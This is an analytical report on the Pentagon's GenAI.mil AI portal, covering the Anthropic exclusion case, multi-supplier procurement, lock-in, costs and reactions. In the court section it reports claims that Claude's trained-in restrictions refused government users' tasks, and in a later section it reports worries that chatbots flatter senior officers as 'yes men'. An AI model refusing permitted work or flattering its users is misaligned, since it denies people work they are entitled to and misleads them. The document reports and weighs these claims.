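The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The judges weighed that financial harm to one company against the prospect of a court managing how the department gets "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness"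 in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

The judges said the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and agreed to hear it quickly. They also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them to the department. The law firm Jones Walker pointed out that Lin had already treated this as a central issue in her March ruling, when she found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a deployed model.

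On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 law covers. They gave three main reasons:

- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain things.
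- Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion".
- A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that the model would work as it needed.

The majority's reasons focus on what Anthropic does before it delivers Claude, rather than on what it can do afterward. Lin had stressed that the company can't access a military network to switch Claude off. In the majority's view, a restriction that Anthropic trains into Claude can cause problems even if the company does nothing to the model after delivery. That is a sound point about how models work, but it could apply to any supplier that trains its model to refuse some requests. The department's uncertainty about the contract was more specific to Anthropic.

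The majority also disagreed with Lin on the Constitution. In its view, the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. The majority also found that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion, though Lin had wanted that chance to come before the penalty. The department reconsidered the exclusion, and Anthropic received the decision by June 4.

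The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin had to judge the designation as well as Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, which the two men had announced in angry posts. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion under a broader law. But the different laws can't explain why the courts also drew opposite conclusions about the department's motive from largely the same events.

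The majority treated balancing the risks as a job for elected leaders and the officials they appoint. The judges wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing on May 19, she had challenged the claim that Anthropic acted in bad faith. "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," she said, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She was referring to Michael's memo, which she said accused the company of "mal-intent". Her colleagues were more concerned with the technology. Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according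 to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The hearing took place four months before the decision, so these remarks are only a partial guide to the reasoning on either side.

Malice matters because of the wording of the 2018 law, which lists sabotage, "maliciously" adding an unwanted function and extracting data, and then adds "or otherwise manipulate". The last phrase could cover only conduct similar to the hostile acts before it, in which case a supplier that openly states its limits and negotiates over them is not a supply-chain risk. Or "manipulate" could have a broad, ordinary meaning that includes shaping what a product will and won't do. The department's case is much easier to make on the second reading.

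### What outsiders made of the rulings

In the D.C. Circuit, outside groups filed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic and one, Thayer's, supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries, the American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. The count shows broad concern about the exclusion, but it is weak evidence about the law, and the court's majority was not persuaded.

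The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

On October 13, Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It said the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). For example, a mapping company might sell the department software for 500 users that locks out the 501st, which also denies the department a function it may want. The secretary would still have to find in writing that excluding the company was necessary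 for national security and that no milder step was reasonably available. The protection this offers depends on how closely courts check such findings, and the September majority deferred to the department.

Legal commentators have mostly discussed whether the ruling will last. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its reading. He argued that Congress's statements about the law point to a different kind of threat. That would support the narrower reading of "manipulate", although judges disagree about how much weight to give such statements when the text is broad.

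Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare, but the pattern is relevant because it comes from the same court and the same kind of dispute.

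National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* disputed that the April decision was a win for the government. It said the judges were right to be cautious but had not decided the case. The September ruling did decide it, so that argument now applies only to the April order.

### What this means for GenAI.mil

Lin ruled for Anthropic four days before ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal on August 31, but the exclusion under the 2018 law still kept Claude off it. The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the exclusion and would not decide the case for almost another month.

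The designation that Lin set aside may not have been the main barrier to the portal. The government told her that the designation legally excluded Anthropic from purchases involving national security systems, and it is unclear whether GenAI.mil is such a system. The 2018 law applies more broadly, and the removal order covered all of the department's systems. The 180 days in that order would have ended on September 1, the day after the launch, or September 2 if Bot Mutiny's date is right.

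Even without either designation, Claude would have needed a contract for the portal. Hegseth's January memo requires "any lawful use" language in all such contracts, and Anthropic had refused to accept that language unless it included exceptions. Lin's ruling did not require the department to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. The department also could hardly have prepared and tested another model in four days.

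The September ruling left Claude's position on the portal much the same, except that an appeals court's decision now supports the exclusion. The department may refuse to buy Claude and may bar contractors from using it in department work. The truck company could use Claude for its delivery vans but not for its Army contract. Other federal agencies are in a different position because Lin ruled against Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products.

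The full D.C. Circuit had not ruled on the rehearing petition by November 20, when Morse wrote about it. Agreeing to rehear the case would not by itself lift the exclusion, and the court could still side with the department. A government win in the Ninth Circuit against Lin's August ruling would not change much for the portal either, since the 2018 law already keeps Claude out.

If Anthropic won both cases, the department would be free to add Claude but not required to. The two sides would still have to agree on autonomous weapons and surveillance, or Hegseth would have to allow an exception to his January memo. Michael's March 4 email suggests that the two sides had once come close to agreeing on wording.

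## What the department gains from several suppliers

In July 2025 the department signed agreements with four developers of frontier models. By September 2026 three of them supplied GenAI.mil, and officials were removing the fourth, Anthropic, from the department's systems. Officials give three reasons for buying from several companies: the models have different strengths, the department can replace a supplier, and competition improves the products. The evidence is strongest for the second reason, although having more suppliers only partly solves the problem of replacing one.

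### What the contracts and the strategy require

The four 2025 contracts had the same purpose and a ceiling of $200 million each, so together they could cost up to $800 million. Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, described them as two-year prototype contracts. The department was paying for four parallel development projects rather than interchangeable chatbots. In its announcement, the CDAO said the awards would also teach the companies about national security needs, but it did not mention any duty to make a product easy to replace or to allow every lawful use.

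Those conditions came with the AI strategy of January 9, 2026, in which the Department of War (2026) made GenAI.mil one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects". The strategy affects suppliers in five main ways:

- The CDAO must arrange for new models to reach personnel within 30 days of their public release. This is a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases.
- Contracts for AI services must include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, which meant by July 8.
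- The CDAO must write benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, also as a primary criterion.
- Program managers who buy AI must insist on modular designs, documented well enough for another company to connect its product without the original contractor's help.
- Measures of use and of effect on missions will mainly decide which tools get more money and which the department retires.

Defense One (2026) reported that people generally see the push for open designs as good for startups. So far, though, the portal offers only products from Google, OpenAI and SpaceX.

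The suppliers do not seem to have met the 30-day target. Gemini in April and ChatGPT Mil at its launch were both reportedly more than seven weeks behind the public versions, and nobody can check whether Grok met the target without knowing its version. Having several suppliers makes it more likely that at least one model on the portal is current, but it also gives the security staff more updates to review.

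### Different strengths

Officials have offered impressions of the models rather than test results. The official who told Tucker that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text was describing a personal preference. At a meeting with reporters on September 10, Emil Michael said that users of the Maven system liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

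Michael had written the department's case against Anthropic, so he was hardly neutral. The users may also have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude. And speed is much easier to notice than accuracy. A logistician can see that one answer took three seconds and another 20, but may not see that the fast one left out a part.

Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, makes a better argument for variety. She expects users who compare models to learn that some are faster or more accurate than others. She made the point about classified networks in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), but it applies equally to the portal. Kahn also wants training against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

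A planner might ask all three models when a shipment will arrive. If Gemini gives March 4 and the others give March 14, the planner knows to check the shipping document. If all three give March 14, they may still be wrong, because they may have used the same outdated file. Comparing answers therefore catches some errors, but it takes roughly three times as much computing. Users also have more to learn, since the department offers separate training for each platform, as Lopez noted.

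### Replacing a supplier

The removal of Claude from classified systems is the best available test of whether the department can change suppliers. Michael estimated on September 10 that about 90% of the work had moved to other models, and he expected the rest to move by the end of September. The Maven work had moved months earlier.

That is fairly quick for software that other contractors had built into their own products, but it missed the 180-day deadline for removing Claude, which passed in the first days of September. Michael said the change had "been great" but gave no figures for its cost or for how well the replacements worked.

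Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake, regardless of the department's dispute with Anthropic. He asked what would have happened if that model had failed to keep up with its rivals. This is a good argument, and it also applied to GenAI.mil before the department added ChatGPT and Grok.

If Google withdrew Gemini now, portal users could switch to ChatGPT or Grok the same day, without waiting for a new contract or security review, though they would lose whatever they had built in Gemini. In July 2026, Gemini was the only model on the portal, and replacing it could have taken months, as adding ChatGPT and Grok did.

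### Vendor lock, and one report built three ways

When the Department of War launched Grok, it said the addition was "eliminating vendor lock". A customer is locked in when the money, staff time, retraining and interrupted work involved in changing suppliers outweigh the benefit. An office can therefore be locked in to Gemini even though ChatGPT is available on the same website.

The following example is invented, and the portal's tools may differ from it in detail. When officials announced the tools, they did not explain how users can export their work.

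Every Monday, a supply office at an Army depot reports which truck parts are running short. A sergeant builds a Gemini agent to produce the report from a stock list and a file of open orders. The sergeant instructs it to flag every part with less than 14 days' supply and to group the results by warehouse. The sergeant then builds a custom GPT and a Grok playbook for the same report, so the office has a fallback.

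| Part of the report | Can it move? | What the sergeant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Yes | Copy the text and adjust the wording |
| Stock list, order file and report template | Yes | Upload the same files again |
| Connection to a shared folder | No | Set it up again, if the new tool allows one |
| Saved history | Only as text | Find old corrections and add them to the instructions |
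| The agent, custom GPT or playbook itself | No | Rebuild it in the new supplier's tool |
| Confidence from earlier checks | No | Test the new version against past reports |

The three versions don't all produce the same list on the first Monday. The depot has 20 oil filters on the shelf and uses 12 a week, so they will last just under 12 days. The Gemini agent flags them. The custom GPT also counts 12 filters in transit, calculates a supply of almost 19 days, and leaves oil filters off the list. Both results fit the instructions, because the sergeant never defined "supply".

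The Grok playbook includes a warehouse that closed in March. Gemini leaves it out only because the sergeant mentioned the closure earlier in the saved conversation. The sergeant adds two sentences to the instructions, telling the models to count only parts on the shelf and ignore the closed warehouse. After that, all three reports match.

Suppose the move takes 10 hours, including the checks. If the new model saves the office 15 minutes a week, recovering that time takes 40 weeks, and the sergeant may reasonably stay with Gemini. At two hours saved a week, it takes only five. The sergeant can make a future move quicker by keeping the instructions and every correction in an ordinary document outside all three tools.

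The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of lock-in across the department. Constantin reported that personnel had built more than 100,000 agents with Gemini's Agent Designer by April. If offices rely on a tenth of them and each takes 10 hours to move, moving them all would take 100,000 hours, or about what 48 people work in a year. That is a small amount of work for a department of 3 million people, but it would fall on the offices that had used the tool most.

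Moving between suppliers may be fairly easy now because the portal has few connections to other systems. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil has no application programming interface for connecting other software, and that they could not use it inside an email inbox or build agents. Agent Designer was already available, so the official may have meant agents that can act in other programs. The official paid for Claude at home and claimed to do four hours' worth of government work there in 20 minutes. The missing features could explain much of that difference, whichever model is better.

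If the department adds such connections, the tool that produces the Monday report could read the stock database and email the results by itself. It would save more time but be harder to move to another supplier. The modular designs in Hegseth's strategy could make the move easier. If the depot's own software sent requests through a common interface, the office could change the model behind it without rebuilding the rest. But that part of the strategy is written for program managers who buy AI, and it is unclear whether it covers agents, custom GPTs and playbooks that employees make for themselves.

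### Competition

In the strategy, Hegseth credits competition for America's lead in commercial AI and wants the same "market dynamics" to guide the department's spending. Having several suppliers should bring the department lower prices and faster improvements. Outsiders can't check whether prices are lower, because the department has not published what it pays for any of the three products. xAI's 42-cent offer to federal agencies suggests that companies will charge very little to win new customers. But that offer ends in March 2027, and a supplier can raise its price more easily once offices have built their work around its tools.

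The evidence on whether competition between suppliers improves the portal's tools is mixed. Google added Agent Designer in March 2026, a month after the department announced that ChatGPT was coming to the portal. Competition for military users may have contributed, but AI companies were also trying to sell agents to businesses, so Google might have added the tool anyway.

Basing spending on usage could also favor the wrong product. Employees had almost nine months to get used to Gemini before its rivals became available, so it could remain the most popular model even if another did the job better. A poor model can also generate extra use, because an employee who has to ask five times for a correct table sends more prompts than one who gets it on the first attempt.

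Measures of mission impact are supposed to correct for this, but they are harder to produce. For the supply report, the CDAO could count how many real shortages each model found and how many it missed. Without such results, the department would choose between suppliers mainly on popularity.

GenAI.mil does not appear to have gained another supplier between the August 31 launch and early December 2026.

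### One contract term for every supplier

Requiring every supplier to accept "any lawful use" also reduces the department's choice. A developer that insists on exceptions, as Anthropic did, can't sell to the department even if its model is excellent. The remaining suppliers may compete on speed, price and quality, but they can't offer stricter limits on use.

The department replies that a supplier is useful only if the military can rely on its product for every lawful mission. In the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, officials said American leadership in AI depends on developers that allow "full and effective use" of their products. Michael said Anthropic "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted". Even with that condition, the department then found eight companies willing to work on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Kahn approved of that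 phrase because she thought it acknowledged public anxiety about military AI.

This reply is more convincing for Maven than for GenAI.mil. Anthropic's two exceptions, for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, do not apply to a depot's parts report or to most of the office tasks officials have described on the portal. The department could have bought Claude for office work on restricted terms and used other models for military operations. It would then have had to track different rules for different products, which a single contract term avoids. But users already have to follow different data rules on different systems, so this seems manageable.

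The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. Mythos is said to have strong cyber abilities, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). If the NSA did use it, at least one agency apparently thought the approved suppliers had no full substitute.

### Secret and top-secret networks

Hegseth's strategy calls for frontier models "at all classification levels". Harper reported that James Mazol, the deputy under secretary, named three destinations in September: SIPR, the department's network for secret information; JWICS, which carries top-secret information; and special access programs, which limit particularly sensitive secrets to approved people.

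The agreements for this work date from May 1, 2026. The department first announced seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined hours later and also described the permitted work as "lawful use" (Oracle, 2026). The agreements cover IL6, for secret data, and IL7, which Breaking Defense calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

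A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies already had contracts at the time of the announcement, while others were still settling the details. Officials gave no dates for the models' arrival, disclosed no payments, and did not answer DefenseScoop's request for more information.

Not all eight companies offer competing chatbots. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply the same families of models as they do on GenAI.mil. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as "infrastructure companies", and Oracle also runs cloud services. Nvidia is best known for AI chips, and it backs Reflection, a newer startup. Some of the suppliers therefore depend on each other. A shortage of Nvidia's chips, for example, could affect several at once.

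Michael said the agreements also brought in open-source models, which he called a new effort for the department. Such models can protect the department against losing a supplier better than another subscription does. If the license allows it, the department can keep a copy on its own machines and run it even after the developer stops cooperating, though it would then need someone else to maintain and update the model.

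### Computing capacity and who pays

Running more models on more networks takes more computing capacity. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in September that AI "is getting put into everything", which scared him mainly because "we don't have the capacity". He said the whole industry had the same problem. He wanted the department to reduce the cost of inference by choosing models of the right size for each job.

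Having several suppliers could help with that if users picked a small, cheap model for simple work. But employees on GenAI.mil choose their own model, and someone shortening an email has little reason to avoid the most powerful one if they don't pay for it. Grok's Auto mode might save some computing by choosing for them.

The Army has already had trouble with unlimited use, according to *AI tokens are a consumable. The Pentagon should manage them like one* (Suhy, 2026). The Army's chief information officer announced unlimited tokens in May, and within weeks technical staff at the Combat Capabilities Development Command, an Army research organization, were told by email to use fewer. Suhy, the technology chief at the contractor Greystones Group, argues that the Pentagon should decide how to share out tokens before it buys them. The episode fits Stanley's warning, but it is only one case, reported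 in an opinion article, and it may not involve GenAI.mil.

Classified work makes the shortage harder to solve. Michael told an audience in June that secret and top-secret work needs a specialized cloud that is "air-gapped", or cut off from other systems. So the department can't simply borrow spare capacity from a commercial data center. Each additional model probably worsens the shortage, because a model kept available occupies hardware even when few people are using it.

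Michael's answer is a program called AI Arsenal, for which the department requested close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027, DefenseScoop reported. The money would pay for AI supercomputers and modernize the department's other computing infrastructure. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* describes a $4.2 billion request for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure" in the same year's budget. It is unclear whether this is part of the $30 billion. All of the $4.2 billion depends on Congress passing it through reconciliation, a special procedure for budget laws, rather than through the regular annual spending bills.

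The department does not appear to have said who pays when an employee sends a prompt on GenAI.mil. The cost could be charged to a central budget or to the user's organization, or it could be covered by a fee that does not change with use. The arrangement can also change after an introductory period. The Army offered its separate chatbot service free for 30 days, after which users needed a subscription, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*. The supplier, Ask Sage, had a contract with a $49 million ceiling.

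GSA also first offered its USAi platform to federal agencies for free and planned to start billing them in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027*. If the Pentagon also started billing, the supply office would have a reason to check whether a cheaper model could produce its Monday report. But it might also stop running the two fallback versions to save money, which would leave it less prepared to change suppliers.

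## How users, experts, lawmakers and the press reacted

Most published comment on GenAI.mil dates from its first weeks, when Gemini was the only model. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 brought a burst of news coverage but very little comment from their users.

### Personnel in December 2025

On December 9, 2025, a pop-up appeared on government computers with a link and the words "I want YOU to use AI". People in one senior Army official's office wondered whether someone had hacked them. Hegseth's memo and video confirmed that the message was genuine but left many other questions unanswered. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) described the reception as mixed, based on interviews with current and former personnel and people in industry. Most asked for anonymity because they lacked permission to speak to the press. The interviews indicate the range of opinion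 but not how many people held each view.

Several people complained that the department had given them no comprehensive guide or formal training, although it had told them not to upload personal data. *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, from the special operations association SOAA, points out that this conflicts with the launch release, which promised free training. Training may have existed without most users hearing about it. One senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use the portal until someone told him which tasks it was for. He said he didn't feel forced to use it, despite Hegseth's order.

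Others were already finding it useful. An infantry corporal outlined his company's standard operating procedures, told Gemini what to include, and found that the draft covered points he hadn't considered. His superiors praised the result, but he warned that everything needed checking. A reservist got usable 60-day training plans, but they lacked the military's doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop".

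A defense official told DefenseScoop that people were "furious" because the portal could do less than NIPRGPT, an older tool that the department was about to shut down. About 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT, according to SOAA, and many of them may have been able to compare it with the portal. Officials use a much lower figure, 80,000 users, as the starting point when they describe the growth of AI use.

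The same official objected that Gemini seemed to draw on stored web pages by default, whereas the older tools searched documents that users had chosen. The official called this "catastrophic for accuracy in any context", which goes too far, because web pages are useful for finding out what a company sells, though they are a problem when Gemini draws on an outdated copy of a regulation. Users could switch the feature off, but a beginner wouldn't know to look for the setting.

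The department later did more to train users, and Collins reported that its task force sent experts to units, but this help reached only a small fraction of users.

### After ChatGPT and Grok arrived

There are few accounts from people who have used the new models on the portal. The official who Tucker reported preferred ChatGPT expressed that view around launch day, before most of the workforce could have tried it.

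The weekly count that Graham reported in September shows how many people used the portal, not what they thought of it. A better sign of their opinion would be how many of those who tried ChatGPT or Grok in September were still using it in November.

The new models probably make the training problem from December worse, because beginners now have to learn how agents, custom GPTs and playbooks differ as well as how to write a good prompt.

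### Wrong answers in official documents

In January 2026, Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, published one of the more detailed critiques, *GenAI.mil*, in Small Wars Journal. He recalls the two New York lawyers whom a judge punished in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Burke, a heavy ChatGPT user himself, finds that it can turn nothing into a 70% product in seconds, but that using it to turn a 95% product into a finished one takes a lot of effort. Finishing the product requires someone who knows the subject well enough to catch the errors, and the people most tempted to rely on a chatbot may be the least able to do that.

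Officials have boasted of drafting reports to Congress with AI, which is an obvious risk because lawmakers may act on what they read. Fortune (2026) also questioned whether AI could overcome the dysfunction of a department that has never passed an audit.

The department responds that people must check the output. Michael estimates that a draft takes five hours instead of 200, which would leave plenty of time for checking. Verifying 60 figures and citations at 15 minutes each, for example, would add 15 hours, and the whole job would still take a tenth of the old time.

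Omissions are harder to catch. If the draft leaves out a failed test, someone who has spent 200 hours with the source material may notice, but checking only the 60 items on the page will not reveal it.

### Lost skills and flattered generals

Some personnel told DefenseScoop they worried that troops would never learn to write or do administrative tasks for themselves. Burke is more concerned about the relationship between leaders and their subordinates. He argues that a soldier who receives an AI-written evaluation may conclude that the boss doesn't care, even if every word is correct.

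His article also contains much of the counterargument. Many leaders already copy evaluations and awards from old ones. Burke's first award for a change of post arrived two years late and was plainly another officer's, with his name substituted. He also cites a 2015 study which found that many leaders invented dates for counseling sessions they had never held. A chatbot's draft that a supervisor reads and corrects would be an improvement on these practices.

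Joe Larson, OpenAI's head of government business, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that ChatGPT would free up time for "the mission". It may save time, but nobody has shown how personnel use that time. Burke cites research by Anthropic in which some workers admitted finishing routine tasks quickly with AI and then zoning out.

Burke also thinks chatbots could be bad for senior officers, who hear little honest criticism and would now have a "yes man" available at any hour. He quotes Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, who said, "Chat and I are really close lately." Burke even warns of "AI-induced psychosis" among leaders. His evidence for this is indirect, mostly research on business executives and a study of how open Army leaders are to other views. But a commander who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a subordinate gives it only one side of the story, and it will tend to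 agree.

Burke hates mandatory training, so he proposes optional courses, perhaps with promotion points for junior enlisted members who complete them. That incentive could work for a corporal but would do little for the generals he worries about most.

### Sensitive data in one place

Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran who founded the military AI company EdgeRunner AI, told DefenseScoop that people paste in too much information, including planning details and internal emails, to get a better answer. His company sells AI to the military, so he has a commercial interest in doubts about the portal, but several service members raised similar concerns. They wanted to know where their prompts went, who could read them and whether the companies would train on them. Google's and OpenAI's promises about training address only the last question.

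Collecting prompts can also create a risk that no single prompt has. A planner might upload a fuel order, a flight schedule and a list of hotel bookings. None is classified, but together they show where a unit is going and when. Chat histories from hundreds of thousands of such users would be valuable to a foreign spy.

Emilia Probasco, a Navy veteran and former Pentagon official, thinks the portal probably improves security. According to SOAA, she told Fox News that some of the workforce had "probably" been using AI on home computers and now had a safer place to experiment. Her view gained support in June 2026, when the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency warned that unauthorized "shadow AI" tools could leak data, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*.

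Probasco was comparing the portal with public chatbots, and she is probably right on that comparison. The portal should reduce everyday leaks, but a break-in could do more damage than a leak from one person's home account. Deleting old chat histories would limit that damage.

### From office work to operational decisions

In December 2025, personnel described mostly clerical uses. Some were already asking whether a chatbot should handle tasks such as filling in the risk assessment for a rifle range or analyzing the weather for a drone flight. They also asked who would be to blame if it made a mistake that nobody caught and someone got hurt.

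These tasks are hard to categorize because they are both paperwork and safety decisions. A chatbot could fill out the range form neatly but leave out that the nearest ambulance is 40 minutes away. The form would contain no secrets, so the portal's data rules would not stop anyone from using a chatbot to write it.

In August, NOTUS asked the Pentagon whether the tools could be used for intelligence analysis, targeting or decisions about force. An official replied only that the tools were certified for CUI at IL5, which concerns data protection.

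OpenAI and the department both respond to this worry by pointing to human control. Larson told Vincent that the company pairs its tools with "meaningful human judgment" in high-stakes decisions, and the CDAO calls people "the ultimate decision-makers". The infantry corporal likewise said he would not like his officers to hand decisions to AI, because human judgment was part of what would get him home to his family in wartime.

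Keeping a person in charge settles who is responsible for the range form, but doesn't ensure that the person reads it. A lieutenant who has signed 30 good forms in a row may well sign the 31st without looking. Requiring certain facts, such as the ambulance time, to come from a named person would therefore probably be a better safeguard than a general promise of human judgment.

Some critics want AI development itself to slow down. The department's top AI officer rejected that in September as "unilateral disarmament", according to Graham. Pentagon leaders had similarly argued a few years earlier that a pause could let adversaries get ahead. The department could accept this argument about national competition and still keep chatbots away from safety forms.

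### Congress

The clearest congressional actions that bear on GenAI.mil concern the department's AI in general.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making its systems safe and trustworthy, in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026). It found that the CDAO, which runs the portal and leads this work, has trouble with staffing and with coordinating the many organizations involved. By February 2026, the office had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions for the work, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The portal had about 1.1 million users by then.

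GAO recommended that the CDAO address the staffing problem and decide who does what in the forum where officials discuss Responsible AI, and how often they meet. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. A Senate report had called for the review in 2024, before the portal existed, but the findings are still relevant because a short-staffed office will find it harder to write the guidance that users wanted.

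The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes two provisions of the fiscal 2026 defense act that could affect the portal more directly. One adds AI to the department's cybersecurity training, which should help with leaks but won't necessarily teach anyone to spot an invented citation. The other sets mandatory timelines for officials who decide whether to authorize cloud services. After the long delays with Grok and ChatGPT, these deadlines might shorten the wait for the next model, but they could also put pressure on the people doing the checks. Congress has also ordered an assessment of the cybersecurity risks from authorized and unauthorized AI software, according to NOTUS.

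The bill for fiscal 2027 was still unfinished in the fall. MeriTalk reported that the House Armed Services Committee had approved its version 44 to 12 in June. An item in the committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*, a package for that bill, asks the department to brief the committee on its use of open-weight models, which an organization can download and run on its own machines. The request is relevant to the department's dependence on suppliers, but it isn't about the three products on GenAI.mil.

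### The press and the public

General news outlets focused mainly on the scale of the August launch and the absence of Anthropic. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez stressed the 3 million people who could use the tools and the routine paperwork they would do. He also recalled the hasty rollout in December and noted that Claude was absent. Gizmodo said the military was going "all in on AI" and called the military's concern about vendor lock "interesting" given the feud with Anthropic. It also called Claude the only major model missing from the portal, but Meta's models, among others, were missing too.

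TechRadar focused more on productivity in *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* and repeated the promise of "immediate" gains from Grok without asking for evidence. It also reported that 1.7 million staff were "actively using" the portal, though the department had said only that this many people had used it at least once.

The military and government press gave readers more information for judging the tools. Military Times explained what kind of information personnel could enter. Tucker covered the months of security testing, and Vincent found out which version of ChatGPT personnel were getting. NOTUS was the most direct about permitted uses, noting that the department had listed "planning" without saying whether that included military operations.

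This coverage is weak evidence of what the public thinks. Fortune, Gizmodo, TechRadar and NOTUS cited no polls in their launch stories, and a reporter's interest in Claude's absence doesn't show that readers share it. A useful poll would separate ordinary work on the portal from combat, since someone who objects to AI choosing targets may not mind a clerk using it to fill in a travel form.
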